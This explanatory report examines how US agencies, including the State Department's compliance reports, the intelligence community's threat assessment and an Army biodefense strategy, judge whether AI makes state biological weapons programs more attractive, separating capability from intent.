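# US government assessments of whether AI makes state biological weapons programs more attractive

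## What would make a biological weapons program more attractive to a state, and who in Washington judges it?

Biological weapons use organisms such as bacteria and viruses, or the toxins organisms make, to cause disease or death. Several governments built them in the twentieth century, and an international treaty has banned them since 1975. Officials now ask what artificial intelligence (AI) changes, because software that helps biologists design medicines may also help a government develop a biological weapon.

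People often merge the claim that AI makes a biological weapons program easier to carry out with the claim that AI makes a government want one in the first place. A state can become much more capable of running a program without wanting one. US agencies publish their judgments on state programs mainly in the State Department's annual report on arms control compliance and the US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and the April 2025 report of a congressional commission on biotechnology dealt with AI and biology more directly.

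### The treaty and its missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and had 186 member states at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Article I obliges members never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Article II obliges members to destroy any of these items they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes.

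Whether the treaty bans an agent therefore depends on its intended use. A laboratory may lawfully grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but the same culture breaks the treaty if the government intends it for a weapon. Specialists call such materials and methods dual-use because they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires chemical plants above certain thresholds to file declarations and admit inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no equivalent to either. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, links this absence to weaker deterrence and detection. Violations are less likely to be exposed, and compliant governments have no easy way to prove their compliance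 to suspicious neighbors. National intelligence services judge compliance instead.

The historical record suggests how uncertain those judgments can be. In a survey of past programs cited in the introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, the collection that contains Paxton (2024), W. Seth Carus counted 44 countries that had come under suspicion since 1915. He concluded that 23 had or probably had a program at some point, three only considered one, and 18 never had one.

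A working group of Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) members has spent four years discussing how to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven subjects. In August 2026, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, described progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, but deep disagreement over controls on transfers. The group had only five negotiating days left before it had to report to a review conference in 2027. On December 7, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

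Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are politically but not legally committed to filing annual declarations about their own biological facilities and activities, called confidence-building measures (CBMs). They created these declarations in 1987, expanded them in 1991 and streamlined them in 2011. More than 110 states, about six in ten members, filed in 2024. The declarations help a state that wants to reassure others, but they are weak evidence of whether it has a weapons program. China has filed every year since 1989 without identifying two sites that the U.S. State Department links to its past program. A state's failure to file is also weak evidence, since dozens of members filed nothing.

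### What counts as a program

Since the treaty turns on purpose, an agency that accuses a state has to decide what a program is. The U.S. State Department defines it as a "leadership-approved effort" that aims to obtain, develop, alter, make or keep biological agents which the state uses, or might use, as a weapon. Such a program, in the Department's view, would probably include one or more of the following:

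- research, acquisition, development, modification, production, retention or testing of agents, or of devices to disperse them, for use as a weapon
- facilities that produce such agents or devices for use as a weapon, or that the state intends for that job
- training, doctrine or plans for using agents as a weapon
- use or attempted use of an agent as a weapon

A modest research effort can count as a biological weapons program even without a stockpile, but only if it has a hostile purpose and the approval of the state's leaders. Skilled biologists, modern factories and powerful software do not amount to a program without both.

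Analysts usually sort the evidence into capability, or what a state can do, and intent, or what its leaders want or have decided to do. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) uses the same two categories in the foreword to its latest ATA, where it describes its job as giving early warning of "changes to adversary intent and capabilities". Intent can depend partly on capability. Participants in a November 2023 NTI workshop described a state's intent as a product of its incentives and its capabilities. Paxton, a senior director at NTI, treats this formula as a simplification to build on.

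### Where AI could enter the calculation

A government considering a biological weapons program weighs the weapon's usefulness against its cost, the risk of failure and the penalties if others find out. AI could change several of these factors.

The most familiar argument is that AI could make a program cheaper and easier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose research Paxton draws on, found that developing biological weapons is expensive and usually falls short of its objectives. If AI took over part of the expert work, a government that already wanted a weapon but doubted it could make one would have less reason to hold back. A lower cost would not sway a government that has no use for the weapon, and it would matter less to the many states that could already afford a program.

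AI might instead make the weapons more useful to a military. Glenn Cross, another scholar in Paxton's notes, suspects that their net usefulness may extend only to small covert operations, and warns that it is hard to predict how advances in biotechnology would carry over to warfare. A change in military usefulness would directly affect a state's desire for the weapons, because armed forces that saw no role for them might start to see one. Evidence of this change would appear more in doctrine, training and war plans than in laboratories.

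Concealment lowers the penalties a state can expect for running a biological weapons program. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in the same NTI collection, want to discourage states through greater transparency, better attribution (establishing who was responsible for an attack) and firmer accountability. Each of these makes a program riskier for the state that runs it. AI that helped a government disguise its work or plausibly deny an attack would reduce that risk. INSS argued in December 2025 that AI could help states obscure their activities or get around checks on compliance with the BWC, but could also strengthen those checks.

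Finally, AI could make a biological weapons program more attractive by changing what a state believes about its rivals, even if it achieves nothing in a laboratory. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Paxton considered how Beijing might interpret American efforts to stay ahead in AI and shut China out of the gains. He cited the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that leaders tend to assume the worst of each other and that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. China might then revise its view of whether the United States wants a biological weapon, and the two could enter a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look like threats to the other. Paxton presented this as a possibility and did not report that Chinese leaders reason this way.

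A country's capability and its intent can change separately. Suppose a country has a large vaccine industry, quiet borders and no weapons program. Its health ministry buys AI tools, and its scientists now finish in a month the design work that used to take them a year. The country's capability in biology has risen, and some of the new skill would carry over to harmful work if anyone ordered it. But no one has ordered it, the cabinet has never discussed a weapon, the army has no plans for one, and the country's enemies and alliances haven't changed. By the State Department's definition, it still has no program. If its leaders then became convinced, rightly or wrongly, that a neighbor was using similar tools to build weapons, their intent might change within a week, without any new software.

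### Why outsiders struggle to read intent

Governments usually want a weapon because it serves some larger goal. Paxton lists security, prestige, bureaucratic autonomy, regime stability and even electoral success among the goals that could shape a state's desire for a weapon, and he expects that desire to change as the goals do. Gregory Koblentz, for example, studied how the Syrian, Iraqi and South African regimes pursued biological weapons to counter threats at home. Prestige may well count against a program. Michelle Bentley argues in the NTI collection that the disgust and stigma surrounding biological weapons push states that have them to hide them. AI has no obvious bearing on several of these motives, such as a ruler's fear of domestic opponents or a military agency's wish to guard its independence.

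It is also unclear whether biological weapons would serve these goals well. In his NTI article, Paxton granted that they could be devastating and cheap to produce, but called them "operationally unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons". Commanders have trouble planning around a weapon if they can't predict when it will take effect or how far its effects will reach. Carus found that most programs between 1915 and 2015 were small, tactical and unsophisticated, and that only the American and Soviet ones were comparable to an atomic arsenal. Experts disagree about whether biological weapons favor the attacker, and defense policymakers often deny that the weapons have any military use. Paxton complains that this debate relies on thought experiments and lacks data on what governments with programs believed they were gaining.

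Some scholars judge whether a state wants biological weapons by its behavior, such as joining or leaving a treaty. Others judge by its capabilities, presuming that a state able to do something has some intention of doing it. Behavior is a poor guide because states work hard to disguise their biological programs, and so are capabilities, because almost any advance in biotechnology could have an entirely harmless use. Satellite imagery and intercepted communications are poorly suited to studying these programs. Human sources do best, but they are unreliable and hard to corroborate.

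The government may also not have decided whether to build a weapon. Vipin Narang, who studies nuclear proliferation, describes "hedging" as laying the groundwork for a weapon while postponing the decision to build it. Paxton thinks the idea may apply to biological weapons but knows of no evidence that any state has hedged with them in Narang's sense. He adds that a state's intentions may become clearer as it moves from basic research toward a finished weapon. AI tools for biological research are used mostly in the early steps, so an analyst who finds them in a military institute learns something about what the institute can do but little about whether it has been ordered to build a weapon.

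Even a company that can read its users' requests has this problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on misuse in September 2026, and Paxton described its method in the NTI article. The company combined technical signs, such as whether the work involved pathogens with pandemic potential, with social ones, such as the user's country, institution and efforts to hide their identity. In one case Claude still supplied information, because the research was dual-use and its stated aim was to weaken a pathogen.

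### How the two annual reports come about

Section 403 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. 2593a) requires the President to submit the compliance report by April 15 each year. PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* includes the statute's text. The Secretary of State prepares the report in consultation with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur. If the President misses the deadline, the Director must give Congress a separate assessment of other countries' compliance by June 15. The April 2025 edition mainly covers 2024, and no 2026 edition appears to be public as of early December 2026.

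Congress receives an unclassified text, with SECRET or TOP SECRET annexes as needed. The law requires a detailed summary of the intelligence behind each suspicion "at least in classified annexes", so the public version can contain a serious accusation with very little of the evidence for it. Each edition must also address significant open questions from earlier ones until the government resolves them, which helps explain why some concerns reappear for decades.

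In this report, the U.S. State Department uses "violation" only where the government has determined that a state broke a binding obligation, and "compliance concern" where it has reason for suspicion but factual or legal doubt remains. It makes no findings that relate solely to possible future breaches, so its findings would exclude even a well-founded prediction that AI will lead some government to start a biological weapons program.

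The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is a forecast required by Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prepares it with all the intelligence agencies. The 2026 edition uses information available as of March 14 and concentrates on direct, serious threats over the following year. The Council gives policymakers more information in classified settings. A forecast about incentives would fit better in the ATA than in the compliance report, but the ATA has only about a page on AI and two on weapons of mass destruction, in separate chapters. Agreement between the two reports is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the intelligence agencies write the ATA and supply factual evidence for the compliance report.

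Both reports use estimative language, which expresses how likely analysts think a judgment is to be true. "Probably" means more likely than not, with real room for error, and "almost certainly" means just short of certain. In the 2026 ATA, for instance, analysts judge that official ports of entry "probably" remain the main route for illicit drugs across the Mexican border and that hardship in Cuba and Haiti "almost certainly" will continue through the year. The weaker terms "could" and "may" mean that something is possible but don't indicate how likely it is. Each term applies only to the claim it is attached to, so a judgment that a state is probably capable of using a technology for weapons work doesn't indicate how likely its leaders are to want to do so.

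## What do the State Department's compliance reports say about Russia, China, Iran and North Korea?

In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive biological weapons programs in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It did not accuse China or Iran of this, but it described worrying research in both countries and acknowledged that it lacked important information. AI appears once in these findings, in a sentence about what China is probably able to do.

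### Russia

The Department assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the BWC's ban on such weapons and its requirement to destroy or convert old ones. The Department traces the program to the Soviet Union, which joined the BWC in 1975 and ran a weapons program that President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992. The Department believes Russia absorbed that program instead of dismantling it, and now has a "highly capable" one that could produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes.

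The public evidence concerns buildings and secrecy. Russia is spending millions of dollars to renovate a Defense Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists studied viruses and worked to turn them into weapons. Russia has never mentioned its military sites in its annual declarations to other BWC members and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program.

These facts show that Russia is secretive about the sites and is investing in at least one of them. A government might also renovate a virology institute for defensive research. The Department wrote only that the modernized infrastructure "could support" an offensive program. It was firmer that the program exists, presumably because of evidence it hasn't published. In 2024 the United States sanctioned three Russian government entities that it tied to chemical and biological weapons programs, and four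 companies that supported such entities. The sanctions show that the US government acts on its findings, but they add little public evidence about biological weapons.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the BWC in 1987. It filed a single declaration, in 1990, stating that it had nothing relevant to report. The Department assesses that the country has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

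Most of the supporting detail describes North Korea's capabilities. The Department says the country can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for use as agents, and that its biotechnology and arms industries could support weapons development. It also says North Korea buys biological equipment, works with other countries on dual-use science, and can genetically engineer organisms with tools such as CRISPR. It attributes the genetic engineering claim to North Korea's State Academy of Sciences and other sources. A country with a modern pharmaceutical industry could do much of this without breaking the treaty. The accusation therefore depends on the Department's assessment that a program exists, for which it gives no public source.

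The nuclear chapter of the 2025 edition also mentions AI. It quotes a clause from the June 2024 partnership treaty in which Russia and North Korea promise scientific cooperation in several fields, including biology and AI. The Department considered what nuclear cooperation might mean for Russia's obligations but drew no conclusion there about biological weapons.

### Iran

The Department continues to assess that Iran "has not abandoned its intention" to research and develop biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes. It adds that Iran has kept the option of turning legitimate health and biodefense research into a capability to produce lethal agents if its leaders demand one. The Department doesn't know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to preserve this option.

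That gap matters because the US definition of a state program requires the leadership's approval. Iran's position resembles the hedging that Narang describes, but hedging is a deliberate policy, and the Department can't tell whether Iran's leaders have chosen to hedge.

The State Department's public evidence on Iran comes partly from open sources, which describe work on bioregulators (natural compounds that control body functions) at universities and research centers linked to the Iranian military. Iran has filed only two declarations since 2011, in 2016 and 2021, and both were incomplete. The Department admits it has trouble distinguishing some of Iran's permitted research and drug production from work the treaty would forbid. It bases its concern on the sophistication of Iran's toxin research and its capacity to produce on demand. The published text does not explain how the Department infers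 intent from these capabilities.

### China

The Department wrote that China "previously engaged" in activities with potential weapons uses, including toxin research for potential military purposes, and that these raise concerns about its compliance with the ban. The Department also lacks enough information to determine whether China eliminated its past weapons program, but it did not find that the program survives. China has never disclosed an offensive program in its declarations, so they don't show what became of one.

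According to the Department, China's old program ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s and reportedly made weapons from several agents, including those that cause anthrax and plague. China joined the BWC on November 15, 1984, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). If the Department's dates are right, the program continued for several years after China joined. The Department is less careful about dates elsewhere in the section. It says production at two sites came before China signed the convention "in 1972", although its own text gives 1984 as the year China joined.

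The recent evidence on China concerns toxins. Chinese research organizations conduct and direct military research on marine toxins, which China leaves out of its declarations. In 2024, military medical institutions also carried out toxin and biotechnology research with potential weapons uses. Such research can also serve medicine and food safety. The Washington Times (2025) reported that US intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as cover for weapons development, but the State Department did not include this suspicion in its public findings.

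### The sentence about AI

The Department ends its account of China's conduct by saying that China "probably is unable to make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation" and "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI and machine learning tools "to advance efforts related to BW [biological weapons] applications".

The second sentence is a judgment about ability, hedged with "probably". The Department did not write that China has used the tools, that the tools have produced anything, or that AI has made Chinese leaders want a weapon more. The judgment is modest because anyone can obtain publicly available software, and a country with China's scientific workforce would almost certainly be able to use it. The same could be true of many other countries with good biologists, so the absence of AI from the other three findings is weak evidence that those states lack the ability.

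Together, the two sentences describe China as able to get software easily but dependent on foreign innovation for complex laboratory equipment. The Department does not say that AI helps China get around its weakness in equipment, and anything a computer suggests still has to pass laboratory tests. The limit on equipment appears just before the sentence about AI, so quoting the AI sentence alone leaves it out.

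The Department placed both sentences under the heading "conduct giving rise to compliance concerns", although they describe an ability rather than conduct. The two formal findings on China and the legal analysis supporting them don't mention AI, so both findings would stand without the sentence about it.

The Department sometimes writes about motive. Its 2019 report said Russia broke a treaty on intermediate-range missiles after years of frustration at being unable to field them while threats grew around its borders, and it quoted Russian officials saying so. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) reproduces the passage. The Department offers no similar explanation of motive when it writes about China and AI.

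On April 22, 2025, The Washington Times reported China's ability to use AI as actual use. Its story began by saying that, according to the State Department, China's military "is using artificial intelligence" in biological and toxin research. It later repeated that the Department had reported this use for the first time, then quoted the Department's sentence about what China "probably is capable" of doing. Chinese military biologists may well use AI, as many other biologists do, but the Department did not publish that judgment. The difference matters because actual use of AI in weapons work would be some evidence of interest in a weapon, while the ability to use it is almost no evidence.

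The newspaper dropped a second hedge when it described China's military as unable to build advanced research equipment. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) followed the Department's text more closely, quoting its assessment that North Korea has a national-level program.

### What changed between editions

The AI sentence first appears in the 2025 edition. The biological chapters of the State Department's 2023 and 2024 editions do not mention AI. Each edition mainly covers the previous calendar year, and the Department changed other wording over the same period.

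| Subject | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No mention | No mention | China "probably is capable" of using public tools |
| China's research | China "continued to engage" in activities with potential weapons uses | Adds "possible development of toxins for military purposes" | China "previously engaged" in such activities, including toxin research |
| China's past program | No production sites | No production sites | Two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao |
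| Iran | A separate plant for a pharmaceutical toxin among the dual-use examples | No mention of the plant | No mention of the plant; suggests that complete declarations could help |
| North Korea | "Probably" able to produce agents; "at least a limited" ability in genetic engineering | Able to produce agents and to use CRISPR | Same abilities |
| Russia | Offensive program; concern about an institute's Yekaterinburg branch | Adds that the program is "highly capable" | Adds details of the renovation at Sergiyev Posad |

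The Department added the sentence on AI in the same year that it slightly weakened its main finding on China. It replaced "continued" with "previously" and referred to research on toxins instead of their possible development. If the Department had concluded that AI made China want biological weapons more, one would expect the finding to become stronger. The change may only be one of wording, since the 2025 analysis still describes research during 2024 with potential weapons uses.

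In 2023 and 2024 the Department also cited earlier reporting that North Korea's biological weapons capabilities were meant to counter US and South Korean military superiority. This was the clearest statement of why any of the four states would want such weapons. The Department left it out without explanation in 2025, in the same edition that introduced AI.

The 2024 and 2025 editions also omit a paragraph on COVID-19 that appeared in 2023. In it, the Department wrote that it saw no connection between the pandemic's origins and China's compliance with the BWC, and that intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not developed as a weapon. The 2023 edition also listed marine toxins among the military research missing from China's declarations, although The Washington Times dated their first disclosure to 2024.

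The largest recent change in any of the findings was a much stronger accusation against Russia, made years before the biological chapter mentioned AI. In 2018 and 2019, the Department wrote only that available information did not allow it to conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted its old biological weapons (BW) program. By 2021, it assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive BW program", as quoted in a measure in the U.S. Congress.

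The list of countries has changed too. In 2005 the Department named Cuba and Syria alongside the current four as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Its report covered seven countries in 2015, only Russia in 2018, and the current four in 2019, so a country's absence from one edition is poor evidence that the Department has cleared it.

The lack of a 2026 edition is likewise no reason to think that the findings have changed, on AI or anything else. When the Trump administration published the 2025 edition, it noted that the report covered events under the previous administration and that later assessments would take account of its own approach to arms control. In a statement prepared for a UN committee that October, the United States (2025) expressed concern that "some countries and non-state actors" were pursuing biological weapons, but that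 wording is too general to update any of the four findings.

### How much evidence the public can see

Critics have long complained that the Department asks readers to take its accusations on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. One example was the Department's claim that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy. In the next sentence, the Department admitted it did not know how many self-sustaining nuclear experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. The piece also argued that the first Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties.

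They used nuclear examples and did not examine the biological findings, but a similar complaint applies to several of those findings, especially the sentence about AI. In that sentence, the Department names no AI tool, Chinese institute or project and cites no source. It also doesn't explain what "efforts related to BW applications" would include, so a reader can't tell whether analysts had evidence of particular work or were drawing a general inference from China's scientific strength.

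The usual explanation for the lack of public evidence is that it is in classified annexes. In 2023 and 2024 the Department said it provided more information on its country assessments at a higher classification, and in 2025 it said that it "may" do so. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since publishing a report from inside a weapons institute could expose the person who supplied it. Members of Congress with access can question officials about the material, but other readers cannot test it, and Carus's survey of past programs shows that suspicions about such programs have often been wrong.

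### The governments' replies

Russia rejects the accusation. Konstantin Vorontsov, who led its delegation to a meeting of BWC members in Geneva in December 2024, told them that Russia "consistently implements all of" the treaty's provisions (Vorontsov 2024, *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). Two months earlier, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called the American claims unsubstantiated and based on "far-fetched speculations", the Russian state news agency TASS reported. The ministry has also answered an earlier compliance report with a long list of countercharges, including alleged problems with US observance of the BWC. The United States maintains that all its activities comply with the treaty.

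According to the State Department, Iran has told other BWC members that it has no biodefense program but has carried out "some defensive studies" on detecting agents and protecting against them. North Korea's stated position is the empty declaration it made in 1990. Neither statement addresses the details of the 2025 findings.

China replied to the 2025 edition within days. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the report "groundless vilification" and accused the United States of ignoring its own conduct (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 25, 2025*, 2025). He did not address the toxin research or the sentence about AI. Zhang's *Chinese military opposes US' false accusations* (2023) reports that China's defense ministry dismissed the 2023 edition in similar terms.

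The United States and China disagree about whether China's annual declarations are complete. According to the State Department, China canceled a meeting on the BWC planned for early 2022, though the two sides did discuss compliance issues in Washington in November 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says China has always met its obligations and calls a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance. BWC members have not agreed on such a mechanism, so inspectors cannot check either government's claims.

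## What do intelligence and military assessments say drives these programs?

The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment attributes weapons programs mainly to governments' fear of one another and does not list AI among the motives. Military officials have come closer to linking technology to what adversaries want. Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative has suggested that American AI policy could give China a reason to reconsider biological weapons.

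### Fear of other governments

The intelligence agencies discuss motives for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together, in a chapter on weapons of mass destruction (WMD). They expect governments' "threat perceptions and competition with other states" to keep driving efforts to modernize, expand and test these weapons. They say countries will probably keep developing capabilities with both small and large effects to give their militaries more options.

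For countries that have no such weapons, the U.S. Intelligence Community names four changes that might lead them to seek some:

- they perceive growing insecurity in their region
- global norms against WMD deteriorate
- they have greater doubts about relying on existing security agreements with others
- they become less confident that the international community would impose credible consequences and keep them in place

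The agencies write only that such countries "may" respond this way. The list also fits some weapons better than others. A government that stops trusting an ally to defend it has a much more obvious reason to want a nuclear weapon than a biological one. Norms and consequences matter more directly for biological weapons because the treaty banning them has no inspectors. AI could weaken the expected consequences if it made attacks harder to trace, but the agencies do not draw that connection.

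Intelligence and military assessments offer one motive specific to chemical and biological weapons (CBW). The U.S. Intelligence Community judges that adversary states "probably maintain offensive CBW programs in part because they perceive" that the United States and its allies have such capabilities. This judgment addresses why states keep existing programs, and it allows for other reasons. It describes what adversaries believe, and the agencies do not endorse that belief.

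Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official in charge of chemical and biological defense policy, said in March 2026 that the United States fully complies with its treaty obligations and that its adversaries lack good faith, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media distribution service. If the intelligence judgment is right, at least some of those adversaries do not believe such assurances. The United States has no inspection system through which to prove its compliance.

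### Assassinations and battlefields

Most states with chemical and biological weapons programs developed the weapons for tactical purposes, such as targeted killings, special military operations, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. The agencies expect this kind of investment to continue for several years. In recent years, some states have also pursued, maintained or expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities. Some will probably spend more on refilling stockpiles, modernizing production and developing delivery systems.

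This emphasis on small uses agrees with Carus's finding that most biological programs of the past century were small and tactical. But the agencies' recent examples of use are all chemical. Russia's intelligence services have used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and its military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. Because the agencies put chemical and biological programs in one category, a reader cannot tell how many of the tactical programs involve biology.

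US intelligence agencies assess that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. All three have pursued pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases, but the agencies describe only North Korea as still doing so. They repeat the State Department's judgment that Iran had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, but they date that judgment to before Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US military campaign against Iran. They are monitoring what Iran has done since and do not say whether the war changed its intention.

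These assessments suggest that CBW appeal to states most for small, deniable attacks. States with CBW programs are developing capabilities that make attacks harder to detect, treat or attribute, which would help an intelligence service that plans to kill a defector abroad. The U.S. Intelligence Community also expects some countries to take advantage of a "perceived tolerance of small-scale use and testing". But it judges that even Russia will probably keep to the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless its war with Ukraine changes significantly.

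### Where AI appears in the ATA

In the ATA's section on AI, the U.S. Intelligence Community writes that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design" and could be used in cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. The agencies do not specify which weapons, and they do not mention biology in the section.

The passage on biotechnology, in turn, does not mention AI. It names four dual-use fields:

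- bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyze biological data
- synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms
- nanotechnology
- genomic editing

The agencies write that advances in these fields "could lead to novel biological threats" or make accidental releases of pathogens more likely. They also report that state programs are pursuing advanced technologies, such as new industrial processes and bioenergy sources, that might help them make agents that harm crops, materials or people.

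Much of modern bioinformatics uses machine learning, so the agencies' list covers some uses of AI without naming it. The lack of an explicit mention therefore doesn't show that the agencies think AI is irrelevant to biological weapons. But the passage concerns what technology might make possible. When the U.S. Intelligence Community explains why states want these weapons, it cites rivals, alliances, norms and punishment, not technology.

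The agencies come closest to connecting technology with a government's decisions when they say that, for WMD in general, more varied options for use and delivery systems "could reduce the threshold for use". This concerns how readily a state would use a weapon it already had. A lower threshold might also make the weapon more worth having, since armed forces get little from a weapon they never expect to use, but the agencies do not draw that conclusion.

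In April 2025, the State Department wrote that China probably could use public AI tools for work related to biological weapons. The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 did not repeat this. It said that China "probably possesses CBW capabilities" that threaten US, allied and partner forces as well as civilians, but did not explain how China acquired them. The assessment covers the whole world in about thirty pages, so the Intelligence Community may have left the point out more for lack of space than because it changed its mind.

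### The Army's biodefense strategy

The US Army linked AI with biological weapons much more directly in its September 2026 update to its 2021 biodefense strategy. Former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wrote in the foreword that biotechnology and AI "are dramatically lowering the barrier to engineering biological weapons". In the next sentence, he wrote that adversaries view these agents as a way to disrupt the Army's logistics, paralyze its mobilization and deployment, and wear down its strength in combat. Vincent (2026) published the passage in *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*.

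Driscoll addresses both how hard the weapons are to make and what adversaries would want them for, but he does not write that the lower barrier caused adversaries' interest in the weapons. An adversary could have hoped to stop American troops from reaching a war long before anyone applied AI to biology.

Unlike the ATA, Driscoll's foreword uses no estimative language, so readers can't tell how confident he was or whether his claim was based on an intelligence judgment. He describes attacks that would cripple an army, while the intelligence agencies judge that most CBW programs serve narrower purposes. The two views are compatible, because the agencies also see some states building large-scale capabilities, and an army has good reason to plan for the attacks that would hurt it most.

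The Defense One headline *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* goes further than the sentences the article quotes from the strategy, none of which predicts that a state will wage such a war. Those sentences include the line about the lower barrier, an aim to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, and an admission that COVID-19 exposed gaps in the Army's defenses.

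The article's other evidence for its headline comes from outside the Army. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told lawmakers that AI could allow more kinds of actors to carry out a large biological attack. Defense One also cited a Stanford paper on using AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, and a warning from Steph Guerra of the research organization RAND that viral weapons "could become much easier to design and produce". All of this evidence is about what AI could enable people to do. Amodei's point matters least for states that already have programs, because they had experts and laboratories before AI arrived.

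Al Mauroni, who writes a newsletter on weapons of mass destruction, thinks press coverage misrepresented the strategy. In *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, Mauroni (2026) notes that both articles he had seen showed soldiers in protective masks, although the strategy concentrates on pandemic preparedness. He quotes Lt. Col. David Kingery, who led its development, as saying that the Army must be able to send forces abroad despite "a global pandemic or some other health event". He is impatient with talk of a "convergence" between AI and biotechnology, and accuses some officials and think tanks of exaggerating biological threats to gain importance or funding.

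His suspicion about their motives is a reason to read the foreword with care, because the foreword was meant to persuade the Army to treat biodefense as a priority, and a writer with that aim has little reason to include caveats. The suspicion doesn't settle whether AI has lowered the barrier.

### Officials on what makes the weapons attractive

Ian Watson, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for chemical and biological defense, made a more direct claim about attractiveness in March 2026. He said that advances in technology and strategic competition had made chemical and biological threats "increasingly dangerous and attractive to adversaries". The quoted words are a paraphrase of his remarks by Tune (2026) in *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*, written for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons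 of mass destruction.

The sentence presents technology as a reason for adversaries to want these weapons, which nothing in the ATA does. But it is weak evidence about AI. It paraphrases Watson, whose own words may have been more careful. It also covers chemical weapons, mentions no particular technology, and gives strategic competition as a second cause. Tune's article doesn't describe any state whose interest has grown.

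Watson was speaking at the launch of *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, a report intended to convince adversaries that a biological attack would gain them nothing. Tune describes its proposal to use AI to help identify who carried out an attack. The intelligence agencies believe that states are looking for weapons that are hard to attribute, so better attribution would make biological weapons less appealing. Army officials told Defense One that showing the Army can keep fighting through an outbreak might also deter an adversary from attempting a biological attack as part of a larger campaign.

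James Giordano heads the National Defense University center that introduced the framework. In a personal essay the same month, *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* (Giordano, 2026), he argued that gene editing, computational biology and other advances have made it easier to manipulate living systems. He wrote that a broader range of potential adversaries "may now perceive biological methods as low-cost, plausibly deniable tools".

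Giordano argues that a weapon is more tempting when it looks cheap and deniable. Giordano bases this on the spread of technology to small laboratories, non-state groups and individuals, who can now do things that once took a national program. The argument applies only weakly to governments, which could already call on national resources, though a small or poor state might be an exception. Giordano also expects the incentive to shrink if adversaries believe the United States can quickly detect an attack, limit the harm and identify the attacker.

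### Could the AI race change what China wants?

The officials quoted so far start from what technology does for a weapon. Paxton, in his September 2026 article for NTI, starts from what the contest over AI does to the rivals' view of each other. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Leaders act on their interpretation of ambiguous signals more than on objective facts, as Jervis argued.
2. Americans as different as Senator Ted Cruz and Dario Amodei want the United States to keep its advantages in AI and lock China out of the gains.
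3. Prominent voices also argue that AI is moving toward a power never seen before, with a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending humanity.
4. China may therefore regard its exclusion from this technology as a threat, whatever reassurances Washington offers.
5. That suspicion spreads to biology, and China revises its judgment of whether the United States wants a biological weapon.
6. The two countries enter a security dilemma, which can lead to an arms race.

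Paxton's fifth step is conditional. He is concerned about the United States pursuing AI superiority without appropriate and comprehensive safeguards, so the outcome depends partly on choices the US government has yet to make.

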